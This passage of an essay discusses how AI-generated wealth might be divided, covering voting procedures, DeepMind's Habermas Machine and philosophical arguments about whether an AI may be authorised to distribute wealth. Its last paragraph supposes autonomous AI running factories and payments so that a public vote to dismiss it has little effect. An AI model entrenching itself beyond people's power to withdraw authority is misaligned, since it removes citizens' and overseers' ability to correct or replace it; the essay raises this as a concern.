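For Miller, the right rule depends on the relationship between the people sharing the wealth. If the public and the AI companies are partners in a joint enterprise, shares should follow contributions. If AI is a common resource like a nation's oil, the claimants are fellow citizens and should get equal shares. People who disagree about whether the owners earned the wealth are likely to disagree about which of these descriptions fits, for the same reasons. Using different rules for different goods can settle many everyday disputes, but it is least useful when people can't agree on what kind of good they are dividing.

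### Letting a procedure choose

People who can't agree on a rule may still be able to agree on a fair way to choose one. Weidinger and colleagues used this argument to justify their veil of ignorance experiments. They followed Gabriel in asking people to choose principles instead of deciding individual cases. The public can debate a short principle much more easily than a large dataset of particular choices.

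A group can also repeat a procedure when opinions change, and people who lose have a reason to accept the result if they had an equal chance to influence it. People may work harder under a rule they chose, as some of the students did.

However, procedures can be equally fair in this sense and still lead to different rules. The 100 voters from the example would get a different result from each of these four procedures.

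| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes for one option, and the one with the most votes wins | Share all, with 45 votes |
| People vote on the options two at a time | Share half, which beats each of the others |
| The owners keep the money unless everyone agrees to a change | Leave it |
| Small groups choose behind a veil of ignorance | Probably the floor, if they behave like the students |

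A libertarian who understood this table would argue for unanimity, and an egalitarian for a single vote. Existing institutions can end the argument. Most democracies already have a process for passing tax laws, and citizens who accepted it before AI made anyone rich can't easily be accused of choosing it to get their way. But no such institution exists for the whole world, and most of the countries that would vote for global dividends are not home to the AI companies.

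Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles, and that experiments alone are not enough because "democratically legitimate avenues are required". On that view, a veil-of-ignorance study like theirs provides proposals for voters or legislators to consider.

### The Habermas Machine

Voting counts opinions as they are, but discussion can change them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it after a free exchange of reasons. Researchers at Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after him, a system that helps groups find statements they can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

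Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model uses these to draft several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

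Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on a question that had split them evenly. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population.

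A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The more important result for dividing AI wealth is that successful final statements included points from members who disagreed with the majority, as well as the majority's view.

Critics have questioned whether this counts as deliberation. When the study came out, Sammy McKinney, who studies deliberative democracy at Cambridge, told The Guardian that participants had no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy with people who held other views. In the same article, Melanie Garson, an expert on conflict resolution at University College London, worried that a group's statement might do the most harm to minorities too small to influence it. The researchers acknowledged that their system could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. For instance, if participants wrongly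 believed that AI companies pay no tax, the system could have produced a well-written statement based on that mistake.

Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object more broadly in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) that some parts of democracy, such as listening to opponents and working out a position together, are valuable in themselves. They argue that automating these parts would lose something even if the result were the same. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions but let them strengthen public debate, for example by helping citizens find information. This leaves some room for a tool like the Habermas Machine, as long as nobody treats its statements as decisions.

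People can also endorse the same statement without agreeing on a policy. All 100 voters in the example might endorse "Everyone should share in the benefits of AI", since a floor, a dividend and a voluntary pledge could each be described that way. A system that searches for wide approval is rewarded for wording that hides such differences. In a fairer test, groups would have to agree on a number, such as the height of the floor. The mediator should also come from an organisation with nothing at stake, because Google is one of the companies whose profits the group would be dividing.

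### Who gave the AI the right to decide?

All these approaches assume that people could recognise a good enough rule if they found one. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron denied that this would settle the matter. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he criticised Rawls for expecting people to disagree about religion and the good life but agree about justice. Waldron pointed out that in real politics they disagree about justice just as deeply and sincerely. They still need a common decision, and he defended majority voting as a way to reach one that gives every person's view equal weight.

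The philosopher Richard Arneson argues the opposite, that a procedure is legitimate only to the extent that it produces just results. If an AI reliably divided wealth better than any parliament, his view would give a strong reason to let it do so. This has some force, since a hungry person gains more from a good system that nobody voted for than from an elected government that does nothing. But to know that the AI's results were better, people would need to agree on what a just result is, and the egalitarians and libertarians in the example don't. Each side would consider the AI's judgement reliable only when it matched their own. Arneson's position works best where nearly everybody agrees, as they might about preventing starvation, and worst for dividing what remains after that.

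On Lazar's account, even an excellent rule would not by itself justify an AI's power to distribute wealth. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024) and related work, he argues that anyone who exercises power over others has to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they should be the ones using it. A good distribution meets only the first demand. Consistent decisions, explanations and appeals help to meet the second. The third requires authorisation, meaning that the people subject to the power, or their representatives, have given the decider the right to exercise it.

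The Windfall Clause shows how a plan can meet some of these demands and not others. Suppose a company kept its pledge and had an AI give $488 billion to the world's poorest people by a published formula, with a right of appeal. Many people would approve of the purpose, and the procedure might be flawless. But a private company and its software would decide how much each country received, the total would be larger than most national budgets, and the people who depended on the money couldn't vote them out. A defender could reply that donors don't need permission to give away their own money. That is a good argument for a small gift, but it is weaker when millions of people live on the gift, and it doesn't address the objection that the money was never the company's to give.

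How much authorisation an AI needs depends on how much it decides. If a legislature set up a fund and fixed an equal dividend, an AI could divide $350 billion by the number of citizens and send the payments with no more authority than a tax office's software. If the law told it only to "share the wealth fairly", it would be choosing on everyone's behalf whether to divide the money equally, by what people deserve or by what they need. A legislature could pass such a law, but it would have left the AI to settle the question that citizens disagree about, and voters who disliked the answer would have no clear decision to blame their representatives for.

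People must also be able to withdraw their authorisation. Voters can replace the president who nominates Sanders' commissioners, though only slowly. Growiec and colleagues consider an economy partly controlled by autonomous AI, and note that inequality among a country's people is the same whether an AI or foreign owners keep the gains. But it could make a large difference to whether people can withdraw authorisation. A government can tax or expel a foreign company, but if an AI ran the factories, held the accounts and made the payments, a vote to dismiss it would have little effect unless people could still do those jobs without it.
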